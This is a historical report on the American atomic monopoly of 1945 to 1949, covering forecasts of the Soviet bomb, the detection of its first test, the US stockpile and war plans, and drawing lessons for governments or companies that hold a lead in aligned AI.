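# The American Atomic Monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a Precedent for a Lead in Aligned AI

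## The four years of the American monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 16 July 1945, when it tested one in the New Mexico desert, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one in Kazakhstan. Historians call this period the atomic monopoly. During it, the American government dropped two bombs on Japan, offered on certain conditions to hand the technology over to an international body, failed to agree with the Soviet Union on those conditions, and kept building bombs. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) have recently returned to this period because a state or a company may one day hold a comparable lead in AI and face similar choices.

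### What a bomb requires

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. When a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, strikes an atom of the right kind, the atom splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which split other atoms. This chain reaction keeps growing only if there is enough material in one place, an amount physicists call the critical mass. Material that can sustain the reaction is called fissile, and bomb-makers in the 1940s had two choices, uranium-235 and plutonium.

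Both were very hard to get. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, explained the difficulty to the Secretary of War in an April 1945 memorandum, *Atomic Fission Bombs*. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium (Groves, 1945). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves identically in any chemical reaction, so engineers had to separate the two by their slight difference in weight. They pumped a uranium gas through a long series of porous membranes, which the lighter atoms cross a little more easily. They held a liquid uranium compound between a hot surface and a cold one. They also shot electrically charged atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. In the end they combined the methods, feeding partly enriched uranium from some plants into others.

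Plutonium required a different process. Workers loaded cylinders of uranium into an early nuclear reactor, a large block of graphite, where some of the uranium-238 atoms captured neutrons and turned into plutonium. After about three months, they removed the cylinders and extracted the plutonium chemically, which was possible because plutonium and uranium are different elements.

A country with enough uranium-235 could make a bomb by firing one piece of it into another down a short gun barrel. Groves was confident enough in this design to plan on using it without a full test. Plutonium gives off stray neutrons that would spoil a gun-type bomb before the pieces met, so it had to be crushed by a surrounding sphere of high explosive. This design was harder, and the scientists had to test it.

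The monopoly depended more on the scale of the plants than on the design of the weapon. The Tennessee site alone covered about 59,000 acres, and Groves counted some 47,000 people operating it and 32,000 still building it. A second complex, at Hanford in Washington State, made the plutonium. The monopoly also depended on uranium ore. Groves knew of only three fairly large sources, in the Belgian Congo, northern Canada and the Colorado plateau. The Congo deposits were by far the richest, and the United States and Britain had already contracted for them.

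The physics offered no such protection. German chemists discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938 and published the result within weeks, and other laboratories quickly reproduced it. By the start of the Second World War, scientists around the world understood that a bomb was possible in theory (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*), and Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all began programmes. In a message to Congress in October 1945, President Harry Truman acknowledged that the essential theoretical knowledge was "already widely known" and said he expected foreign research to catch up "in time" (Truman Library, 1945). He did not say how long that would take, and his advisers' estimates differed by more than a decade.

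In the same message, Truman distinguished this theory from the manufacturing processes, which he did not propose to share. In 1945 the United States alone had working plants, experience running them and a strong position in ore. After Hiroshima, every government also knew that an atomic bomb could be built.

### The Security Council and the veto

Truman wrote to Congress less than four months after the United Nations Charter was signed, and the United Nations became the place where governments argued about the bomb. Its Security Council deals with threats to peace. The Council has five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), and each can veto any decision that is not merely procedural by voting against it. The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* attributes this right to the five countries' key roles in founding the organisation. In 1946,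 under the original text of the Charter's Article 27, such a decision needed seven votes, and the permanent members had to concur.

If inspectors caught the Soviet Union or the United States making bombs in breach of a treaty, that country's delegate could veto the penalty. An American official could reasonably conclude that a control scheme with a veto was worthless. The Soviet government saw the veto as its only protection in an organisation where most members sided with Washington. That is why, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Soviet diplomats accepted the American proposal for an atomic energy commission in December 1945 with a single change. They required the commission to answer to the Security Council on security matters, rather than to the General Assembly, where a majority decides and no country has a veto.

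### The people

Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died, and held office throughout the monopoly. Joseph Stalin, who led the Soviet Union, sped up its bomb project after Hiroshima.

Henry Stimson, who had supervised the Manhattan Project as Secretary of War, urged his cabinet colleagues in September 1945, days before he retired, to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb. James Byrnes, Secretary of State from July 1945 to January 1947, first hoped that the bomb would strengthen his position in negotiations, but found that it did not and turned towards an agreement. Groves thought that the United States could corner the world's good uranium and so stay ahead for a long time.

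Dean Acheson, Byrnes's deputy and later Secretary of State, chaired the committee that worked out an American policy on international control. David Lilienthal came from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, to lead the committee's expert consultants. He later became the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, a domestic agency separate from the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied most of the consultants' ideas.

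Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, presented the American plan to the United Nations. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, opposed it.

### An outline of events

- 16 July 1945. American scientists exploded a plutonium device near Alamogordo, New Mexico, in a test with the code name Trinity.
- 6 and 9 August 1945. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Jennifer Keene, the historian who introduces the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945), puts the immediate deaths at 80,000 and 35,000. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.
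- 24 January 1946. The General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), a month after the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had agreed on it in Moscow. Relations then worsened quickly. In February the press revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and in March Winston Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech.
- 16 March 1946. Lilienthal's consultants finished the study that became *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues. They proposed that an international authority should own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere.
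- 14 June 1946. Baruch presented his revised version, the Baruch Plan, to UNAEC, with penalties that no country could veto. Five days later Gromyko proposed to ban the bomb first and settle controls afterwards.
- 30 December 1946. UNAEC approved a report along American lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Later accounts muddle this vote: the Department of Energy dates it to 31 December, and Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled the result home that same evening and left no doubt that the Commission itself had voted. The abstentions amounted to a rejection, since any scheme still had to pass the Security Council. Days earlier, Soviet physicists had started up their first reactor.
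- 24 June 1948 to 12 May 1949. Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of occupied Germany. American and British aircraft supplied the city until Stalin lifted the blockade.
- 29 August 1949. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb near Semipalatinsk, to the surprise of most American planners. Truman announced the news on 23 September. In the statement, which the Truman Library (1949) holds, he quoted his own message of 1945 about foreign research catching up and repeated his call for international control.

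UNAEC had stopped work that July. Four years of monopoly had produced no agreement, and no atomic attack after Nagasaki.

### Why the case interests people who plan for AI

Writers on AI often compare it to the atomic bomb. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Several of them concentrate on the years between the discovery of fission and the Trinity test, when physicists expected a weapon that nobody yet had, roughly as some researchers today expect AI far more capable than people. The monopoly years correspond to a later stage, when one party has the technology and others do not.

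Countries have often led in a new weapon, but they have seldom discussed handing it over. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the mid-1940s as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race, and when influential people in the leading state considered giving up their monopoly. They admit that the evidence is weak, because this is a single case and one large shock might have changed the outcome. They therefore put less weight on the failure of the Baruch Plan than on how officials took in information, formed beliefs and made plans. Their account also documents the American side much better, because historians have written less about Soviet decisions.

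Nic Lewis, a historian at the Los Alamos laboratory, asks "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" in an article by Summerscales (2026), *The Race to Nonproliferation*. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the leaders in AI deliberately give up their lead. In its scenario, humanity delays superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field) until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up.

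The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, goes further and doubts that a monopoly is safe in anyone's hands. He points out that countries have used atomic bombs in only one war, when one country had them all, and in his view restraint came after the Soviet Union got the bomb. But for four years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States could have dropped another bomb without fear of an atomic reply, and it did not, even during the Berlin blockade. Basu's example shows that a monopolist at war may use the weapon, but not that restraint had to wait for a rival.

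Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. AI does differ from the bomb in important ways, including that private companies build it. But as Hatz fairly replies to this sort of criticism, a precedent can be useful without being a close match. It can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why.

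This report compares the American atomic monopoly with a lead in AI that the leader can trust. AI is aligned if it reliably does what its developers or users intend and does not work against them. Without that assurance, a company may be well ahead of its competitors and still be unable to use its AI.

The size of a lead is separate from how its holder uses it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A defensive lead is one that its holder uses to protect against a danger rather than to conquer. For example, a state might use its AI to find and repair weaknesses in software before somebody else's hostile or unsafe AI can exploit them. The same lead could fit both descriptions, which causes trouble because a rival can see roughly how strong the leader is but has to guess at its intentions. According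 to the Department of Energy, Washington regarded its bombs as a deterrent to Soviet troops in Europe while its own army shrank. Moscow, according to Summerscales, saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to keep American nuclear dominance.

### The decisions

The holder of such a lead has to judge how long it will last and what the weapon can do. It has to decide what to keep secret and who at home will control the weapon. It also has to decide what to offer its rival, how much inspection to demand, and whether anything short of a world government would be enough. Some Americans asked whether to attack the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb. The government also had to work out what the monopoly could achieve in diplomacy, and it had to respond when the monopoly ended in 1949.

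These decisions overlapped, and officials often made them in the wrong order or without realizing it. The estimate of how long the lead will last still comes first, because most of the other decisions depend on it. A government can hold out for a perfect treaty if it expects to stay ahead for twenty years, but not if it expects only four.

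## Estimating how long the lead will last

American officials knew before the first test that other countries would eventually build the bomb. In April 1945, Stimson told Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not be the only country with the bomb indefinitely. He did not give a number of years, but over the next four years scientists, generals, senators and intelligence analysts gave estimates ranging from two years to never.

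### The forecasts

In September 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, told Stimson that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates to the same month their argument that a free country could not keep the secret for long. They therefore favoured exchanging scientific information through an international organisation with access to every laboratory and plant. Groves contended in 1945 that the Soviets would need twenty years, and he expected the bomb to give the United States a long military and diplomatic advantage. Each forecast suited the policy its author preferred, and Stimson had no easy way to tell whether the forecast had led to the policy or the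 policy to the forecast.

James Chadwick, the chief British adviser on the bomb, gave a middle estimate after the bombing of Japan. Time's *Atomic Age* reported him as saying that any nation with the raw materials could make a bomb in five years without American help.

Groves did not always predict twenty years. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a historian's survey of these forecasts, reports three different estimates from him in three months of 1945. In September he told War Department officials that the Soviets would need three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if they made a major effort, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a powerful country starting without particular ideas would take between five and twenty years, depending on how hard it tried and how far it ignored security. In November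 he told the Senate that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years, and more likely twenty, if they worked in complete secrecy.

Many of the physicists who had worked under Groves knew their Soviet colleagues from before the war and rated them highly. Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the chain reaction in 1933, told Congress that the Soviets might take six years to build a bomb. In a 1946 article, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz compared the motives, scientists, industry, starting points and uranium access of several countries, including the Soviet Union, France, China, Sweden and Argentina, and estimated five years.

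Other physicists expected a longer wait. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory that built the first reactor, told a reporter in 1948 that the Soviets needed at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote the same year that they would not succeed "for a long time to come". When questioned about this at a hearing in 1954, he admitted that it was a bad guess. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican on foreign policy, had no technical knowledge. He wrote "perhaps two years" in December 1945 and extended this to at most five years the following spring.

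The government's official forecasts came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, the analytical branch of the CIA and of the agency that preceded it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces these forecasts. In October 1946 the analysts expected a Soviet bomb to reach production between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they were almost certain that the Soviets could not produce one before 1951, and doubted that they could before 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Steury observes that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate as the analysts did more work on them. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee came closer in July 1948, when it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

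The table compares these forecasts with the test of 29 August 1949. Where a forecaster gave a number of years, the date shown is that many years after the forecast.

| Forecaster | Time of forecast | Expected date | Compared with the actual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1947 to 1948 | 1 to 2 years early |
| Chadwick | 1945, after the bombing of Japan | About 1950 | About 1 year late |
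| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | About 1955, at a peacetime pace | About 6 years late |
| Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 1950 to 1965 | 1 to 16 years late |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Vandenberg | December 1945 | Late 1947 | Nearly 2 years early |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years late |
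| CIA's predecessor | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years late |
| CIA | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 | More than 3 years late |
| Compton | May 1948 | 1952 or later | More than 2 years late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 | Over 1 year late |
| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | Mid-1953; mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly 4 years late; 10 months late |

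Gordin noticed that people with more access to secret information tended to expect the monopoly to last longer, and that the shorter estimates of less informed people were more accurate. Groves, who knew more about the American project than anyone, made some of the worst estimates.

### Why most of the forecasts ran late

The most damaging mistake concerned uranium. Britain and the United States had set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's ore, and in December 1945 its chairman, Groves (1945), reported that the Trust's member nations controlled 97 per cent of output from the countries then producing uranium. The figure described existing mines, not all the uranium there was, though Gordin gives it as a share of the world's known uranium. Hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, because its main use was as a yellow pigment, and governments found plenty once they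 started searching.

CIA analysts relied on prewar geological surveys. They knew that the Soviets lacked the very rich ore that the Americans had, some of it more than half uranium, and had to use ore that was often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. They did not know that by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Hillenkoetter, 1948) that earlier figures for Soviet uranium had been too low. He raised the number of bombs that the Soviets might have by 1955 but did not change the expected date of the first bomb. The shortage of uranium was a main reason for expecting that bomb late, so the new figures should have brought the date forward too.

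The forecasters also had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Groves doubted the country's engineers and thought that a war-ravaged economy could not build an entire nuclear industry. Analysts assumed in 1948 that Western export controls were working and that equipment shortages were holding the Soviet plants back. These difficulties were real, and Gordin says that the uranium shortage and the dilapidated factories slowed the Soviets more than anything else did. But Groves failed to allow for a government that would overcome them almost regardless of the harm to its population.

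Talk of an "atomic secret" made matters worse, because it suggested that the monopoly would last until somebody gave away one piece of information. Physicists tended to think the secret was the physics, while engineers like Groves thought it was the factories and their organisation. In 1946, Barnard and colleagues described the American position more accurately as a collection of plants, materials and skills, including some skills that people learn only by making bombs. A rival could acquire some of these quickly and others slowly.

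American analysts also assumed that the Soviets would take one step at a time, so they counted the time to each step from the one before. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) describes how the Americans themselves had pursued two kinds of bomb side by side and finished the first of each within three days of each other. In July 1949 the analysts had evidence that the Soviets had completed a chemical plant that looked suited to extracting plutonium. In a covering note to that month's estimate, which the State Department (1949) circulated, the official R. Gordon Arneson offered two explanations. The analysts might have misread the evidence, or the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. Either explanation left the earliest date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950. A third possibility was that the Soviets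 would soon have plutonium to put through the plant, and they tested a plutonium bomb eight weeks later.

Many forecasters never specified which milestone they were predicting. To "have the bomb" could mean understanding the design, running a first reactor, exploding a device, or having enough bombs and aircraft to fight a war. Gordin thinks this vagueness explains why so many people agreed on "five years", and why they could keep saying it in 1945, 1947 and 1949. These milestones can be years apart. According to Burr (2009), the Soviet Union exploded a device in 1949 but had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951, and began to produce them in quantity only in 1953. The CIA's forecast of mid-1953 was therefore a poor one for the first test, but would have been a good one for mass production.

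Bureaucratic interests influenced the estimates. The Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, favoured an early date for the first Soviet bomb, while the Navy, which feared that the new weapon would make it obsolete, favoured a late one. The CIA's analysts gave the matter little attention. Steury counted about 80 estimates from their office between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

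### What the Soviet project had

The Soviet Union began its nuclear project before Hiroshima. According to Ord, it had an official programme from 1939, gave it much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941, and restored some support in 1943, when the programme employed about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Soviet physicists therefore did much of their theoretical work during the war.

In August 1945 Stalin made this small programme a national priority under Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police. The government searched Central Asia for uranium and took factories from Central and Eastern Europe to supply the chemical industry the project needed. Soviet civilians were living in poverty, but Stalin did not have to worry about their objections. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written two months after the test, attributed the result to the "top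 priority" the project had enjoyed.

Germany and its neighbours supplied much of the missing uranium. Soviet forces found a stock of it in Germany at the end of the war, and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet programme, said that this let the first plutonium-producing reactor start up about a year sooner. Arneson's figures from July 1949 imply that about four-fifths of the ore the Soviets were obtaining each year came from mines outside their borders, mostly from those in Saxony and Czechoslovakia. German specialists also worked for the Soviets. Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for the Nazi government, was producing it in quantity at Elektrostal, near Moscow, by 1946.

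The Soviet Union also had several well-placed spies inside the Manhattan Project. The best known is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos on the British team and passed on details of the plutonium bomb. The device the Soviets exploded in 1949 was almost a copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists could also read the Smyth Report, the official account of the American project that the US government published in August 1945. CIA analysts gave little weight to any of this. As late as July 1950, they believed the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

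Burr, relying on David Holloway's history of the Soviet project, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. It didn't save more because, even with a copied design, they still had to find ore and build reactors to make plutonium. If the estimate is right, a Soviet project without spies would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. Chadwick's and the British committee's forecasts fall within that period, and Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were not far off. The CIA's forecast would still have been about two years too late, so espionage cannot account for most of its error.

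### How the United States found out

In the spring of 1947 the United States had no system for detecting a foreign atomic test. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, discovered this when he asked what the military was doing about it. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* (2006), Strauss took the problem to James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, who at first refused to believe him. That September Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, assigned the job to the Air Force.

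An atomic explosion leaves radioactive debris, which the wind carries for thousands of miles. Oppenheimer thought that the particles from a bomb exploded high in the air would be too few and too small to catch, and he called the plan to collect them "nonsense". Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of a small Boston company named Tracerlab, spent most of a night in March 1948 doing the calculations. He concluded that the hot debris would condense into particles large enough to collect, and American tests in the Pacific that spring confirmed this.

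By April 1949 weather aircraft were flying regularly over the Arctic and the North Pacific with paper filters that trapped dust from the air. When a filter came back unusually radioactive, Tracerlab's chemists dissolved it and separated out several radioactive substances that fission produces. Each of these decays at a known rate, so the chemists could calculate when it had formed. If they had all formed at the same moment, they had come from a bomb. The system raised 111 alarms in its first months, all from natural causes.

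The 112th alarm came on 3 September 1949, from an aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska. Truman received the first report six days later. *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019) relates that Hillenkoetter wrote of "abnormal" radioactive contamination over the North Pacific but would not yet commit himself to a cause. It could have come from an atomic explosion in Asia, a Japanese volcano that had erupted on 2 September, gas from the American plutonium works at Hanford, or waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. More flights collected more samples, and British aircraft and American rainwater collectors found the same debris. By 14 September nearly all the experts analysing the data believed that it came from a bomb. Tracerlab put the explosion at midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, one hour off the actual time. A panel under Bush accepted the findings,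 and Truman received confirmation on 20 or 21 September (accounts differ).

On 20 September CIA analysts, who had little to do with the scientists studying the debris, issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Three days later Truman announced that the Soviets had already tested one. In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee, "I don't think we were taken by surprise," and said the CIA had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest possible date. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the most probable date, mid-1953. Senator Eugene Milliken called it a very bad estimate, while Representative Chester Holifield objected that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia like groceries.

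The announcement also shocked the Soviet government. It had kept the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to build bombs faster, and it did not know that anyone could detect a test from so far away.

### The signs that forecasters could have used

Holifield had a point. The CIA had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and Soviet physicists had stopped publishing anything useful. Soviet public statements were also unreliable. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, hinted in November 1947 that the atomic secret had "long ceased to be a secret", almost two years before his country had a bomb. The Soviets had a motive to bluff, since an enemy who believed they had the bomb would be less likely to attack.

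Good evidence reached Washington from Bitterfeld, an industrial town in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant there had begun to make very pure calcium. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Chemists use calcium of that purity to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody had another use for so much of it. Shipping papers from July 1947 showed three rail cars of it bound for Riehl's plant at Elektrostal. Wartime aerial photographs of the Bitterfeld plant agreed with the engineer's account.

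Analysts calculated from these shipments that the Soviets could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and in June 1947 they acknowledged signs of two large plutonium reactors under construction. They then rejected the conclusion because the Soviets had too little ore for such a project, according to estimates from geological surveys. Steury suggests that analysts with a scientific background trusted the surveys as hard data and were not used to working with reports from secret sources.

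The same June report contains a calculation that would have worked with one correction. The analysts supposed that the Soviets had, at best, just reached the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, when their first small reactor started up. The Americans had needed two years and seven months to get from there to the Trinity test. Adding this to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". But the Soviets had started their first reactor in late December 1946. Counting from that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test. Steury considers the American timetable a poor model for the Soviet project, but it worked well here once the starting date was corrected, though the close match is partly luck. A forecaster without secret information could have made a rougher version of this calculation. The Americans had taken about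 three and a half years to build a bomb, so a determined rival starting in August 1945 might have one by early 1949.

### Judging a lead in AI

Gordin compares these forecasters with people who now try to predict AI. Both lack information that rivals keep secret, though governments held the secrets in the 1940s and companies now hold many of them. Forecasting AI is harder in one respect, because people still disagree about what would count as the equivalent of the atomic bomb, whereas everyone after Hiroshima knew what the bomb was.

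One simple way to measure a lead in AI is to count the months between the best model reaching a certain score on a test and a rival's model matching it. This measure is based on observation, as was the detection of the Soviet atomic test from radioactive dust on air filters. But it is available only after the rival has matched the score, and it covers only the models that outsiders can try. If either side is keeping a stronger model to itself, the real gap may be much larger or smaller than the measured one.

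Matching a score is also a narrow achievement, as exploding a single device was in 1949. A rival might match the leader's best model but have too few computer chips to run many copies of its own. It might have copied the leader's methods, so the time it took to catch up would reveal little about how fast it could advance alone. The score also doesn't show whether the rival's model is aligned. A company could be a few months behind on every test but years behind in alignment, or ahead in alignment despite lower scores.

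The leader therefore needs separate estimates of events such as when a rival will match its current model, when the rival will be able to run that model on a large scale, and when the rival will be able to trust it. The experience with Bitterfeld is also a reason to watch what a rival buys and builds. Orders for chips and new power supplies for data centres may reveal a large project before any test score does, if the analysts are willing to change their estimate when the orders contradict it.

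## Measuring what the weapon could do

Most officials who argued about how long the monopoly would last assumed that it gave the United States great military power in the meantime. Few of them knew how many bombs the country had or whether its aircraft could deliver them. Until 1948 the United States had few bombs, few aircraft that could carry them and poor information about where to drop them.

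### The stockpile

According to figures declassified by the Department of Energy, the United States had 2 atomic bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The 13 bombs of 1947 had an average explosive power of 20,000 tons of TNT.

The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from NRDC, an American environmental organisation, gives higher figures of 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 for the ends of the same years. The two lists probably come from the same data, because each NRDC figure is halfway between two successive Department of Energy figures, after rounding. The Department of Energy's figures seem to describe the middle of each year, and NRDC appears to have estimated the stockpile six months later.

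Even the lower figures overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. It stored its bombs in pieces, and a trained team needed about two days to put one together. In April 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had just taken over the weapons, told Truman that the country probably had enough parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. By then Truman had been president for two years, and his government had already offered to give up its bombs under the Baruch Plan.

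The military planners knew even less. In September 1945, when the country had one or two bombs, the Army Air Forces asked Groves for at least 123 and ideally 466, which he thought excessive. A January 1946 plan used a figure of 196 bombs, when there were fewer than ten. Secrecy kept most planners ignorant until the end of 1947. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), a student essay based largely on the work of military historians, describes planners who counted on at least 100 bombs for a war in which they would have had about half that many.

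Congress was not much better informed. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes part of a 1949 speech by Brien McMahon, the senator who had written most of the law on atomic energy. He asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

Production rose quickly towards the end of the monopoly. The Department of Energy counts 4 new bombs for 1947, 43 for 1948 and 123 for 1949. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, the United States began building its first mass-produced bomb in March 1949. The 1947 stockpile was therefore a poor guide to the American position two years later.

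### Getting a bomb to its target

Strategic Air Command, which the Army Air Forces set up in March 1946 to run their long-range bombers, was responsible for delivering the bombs. By 1947, according to Battle, it had half the people it was supposed to have and 22 aircraft able to carry an atomic bomb. These were modified B-29s, the type that had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Air Force had shrunk from 230 aircraft groups to 55, and only two were fit for operations. Planners wanted three atomic bomber groups, but *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody 1995), the Air Force's official history, reports that the Air Force still did not have them at the end of 1947.

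A B-29 could not fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and back, so the planners needed airfields in England, Egypt or Okinawa. The Cairo–Suez area had only one runway long enough for a B-29, and officers doubted it could support a fully loaded plane. The few long runways in Britain were not good enough either. Cargo aircraft would have to carry the bombs from the United States in pieces, and in 1948 many of those aircraft were supplying Berlin.

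Air Force planners also considered sending crews on one-way missions. A B-29 that did not have to return could reach up to 80 per cent of the Soviet targets. The crew would crash-land somewhere remote and wait for rescue. A poster in one atomic squadron's operations office showed two airmen with long white beards, still waiting in the Ural Mountains. General Partridge, whose staff drew up the requirements for new aircraft, thought one-way missions were the cheapest way to fight, and said, "Kiss them goodbye and let them go." General Thomas Power doubted that crews would obey, since they were not stupid and might change the plan on the way.

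No American fighter could fly far enough to protect the bombers, and crews who reached the Soviet Union would have had trouble finding their targets. By 1947 the Air Force had a list of 4,000 industrial targets, but many were no longer important or could not be found, and the maps and photographs in the crews' folders were often out of date. The Air Force tried to fill the gaps by interviewing former German, Austrian and Japanese soldiers who had fought the Soviets.

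Curtis LeMay, who took over Strategic Air Command in October 1948, replaced its senior officers, mostly with men who had served under him in the Pacific. It took him years to turn it into an effective force. In 1949 only 44 per cent of its aircraft were ready for combat.

### The war plans

American planners expected a war to begin with a Soviet attack on Western Europe. They could not hope to stop the Soviet army on the ground, so they planned to withdraw and bomb the industries that supplied it. They revised the plan almost every year and gave each version a code name.

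The 1946 plan Pincher concentrated on oil, because 67 per cent of Soviet production came from 17 cities. General Frank Everest admitted that there would be too few aircraft to use all the bases on its charts. Broiler, in 1947, was the first plan to give a number of bombs and to call openly for bombing cities. Seven of its 34 bombs were for Moscow. Some Air Force leaders objected on moral grounds. Their chief, Carl Spaatz, replied that the aim was to destroy the source of the enemy's strength and not the cities themselves, though in practice the bombs would fall on cities.

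Neither Pincher nor Broiler became an approved joint plan. The three services did not agree on their first emergency war plan, Halfmoon, until 1948. Its planners expected the first 70 atomic bombs to destroy 72 per cent of Soviet oil production. Trojan replaced it in January 1949, and planners spent the rest of that year on Offtackle.

The table compares each plan's demands, taken from Battle, with the number of bombs that existed. The last column uses the Department of Energy's figure for the year, except for Trojan, where it uses NRDC's estimate for the end of 1948 because that is closer to the plan's date.

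| Plan | Date | Atomic bombs required | Targets | Bombs in existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pincher | 1946 | No settled number (8 to 50 in studies up to 1947) | 17 cities | 9 |
| Broiler | 1947 | 34 | 24 cities | 13 |
| Halfmoon | 1948 | 70 in the first attacks | 210 industrial sites | 50 |
| Trojan | January 1949 | 147 | 70 cities | About 110 |
| Offtackle | 1949 | 220 | 104 cities | 170 |

Every year from 1947, the planners asked for more bombs than the country had. Production would have met Trojan's requirement by the middle of 1949, but by then the Offtackle planners wanted 50 percent more.

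### The Harmon committee

James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, did not believe that air power alone could win a war. According to *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Condit 1996), the official history of the heads of the armed services, he asked the Air Force in the autumn of 1948 whether it could put atomic bombs on their targets. The Air Force secretary replied that General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, was "absolutely certain" that it could. Forrestal was not satisfied, and in October he asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how likely the bombers were to get through and what the bombs would do to the Soviet war effort if they did.

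The Joint Chiefs gave the first question to Vandenberg, who was in effect judging his own work. For the second, they appointed a committee of two officers from each service under an Air Force general, Hubert Harmon. The committee reported on 12 May 1949 in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). Its instructions were to examine only the opening atomic attacks of Trojan, which would last about 30 days, and to assume that every bomb arrived. According to the uncensored copy of the report, the committee also assumed a typical bombing error of 3,000 feet, meaning that about half the bombs would land within that distance of the aiming point.

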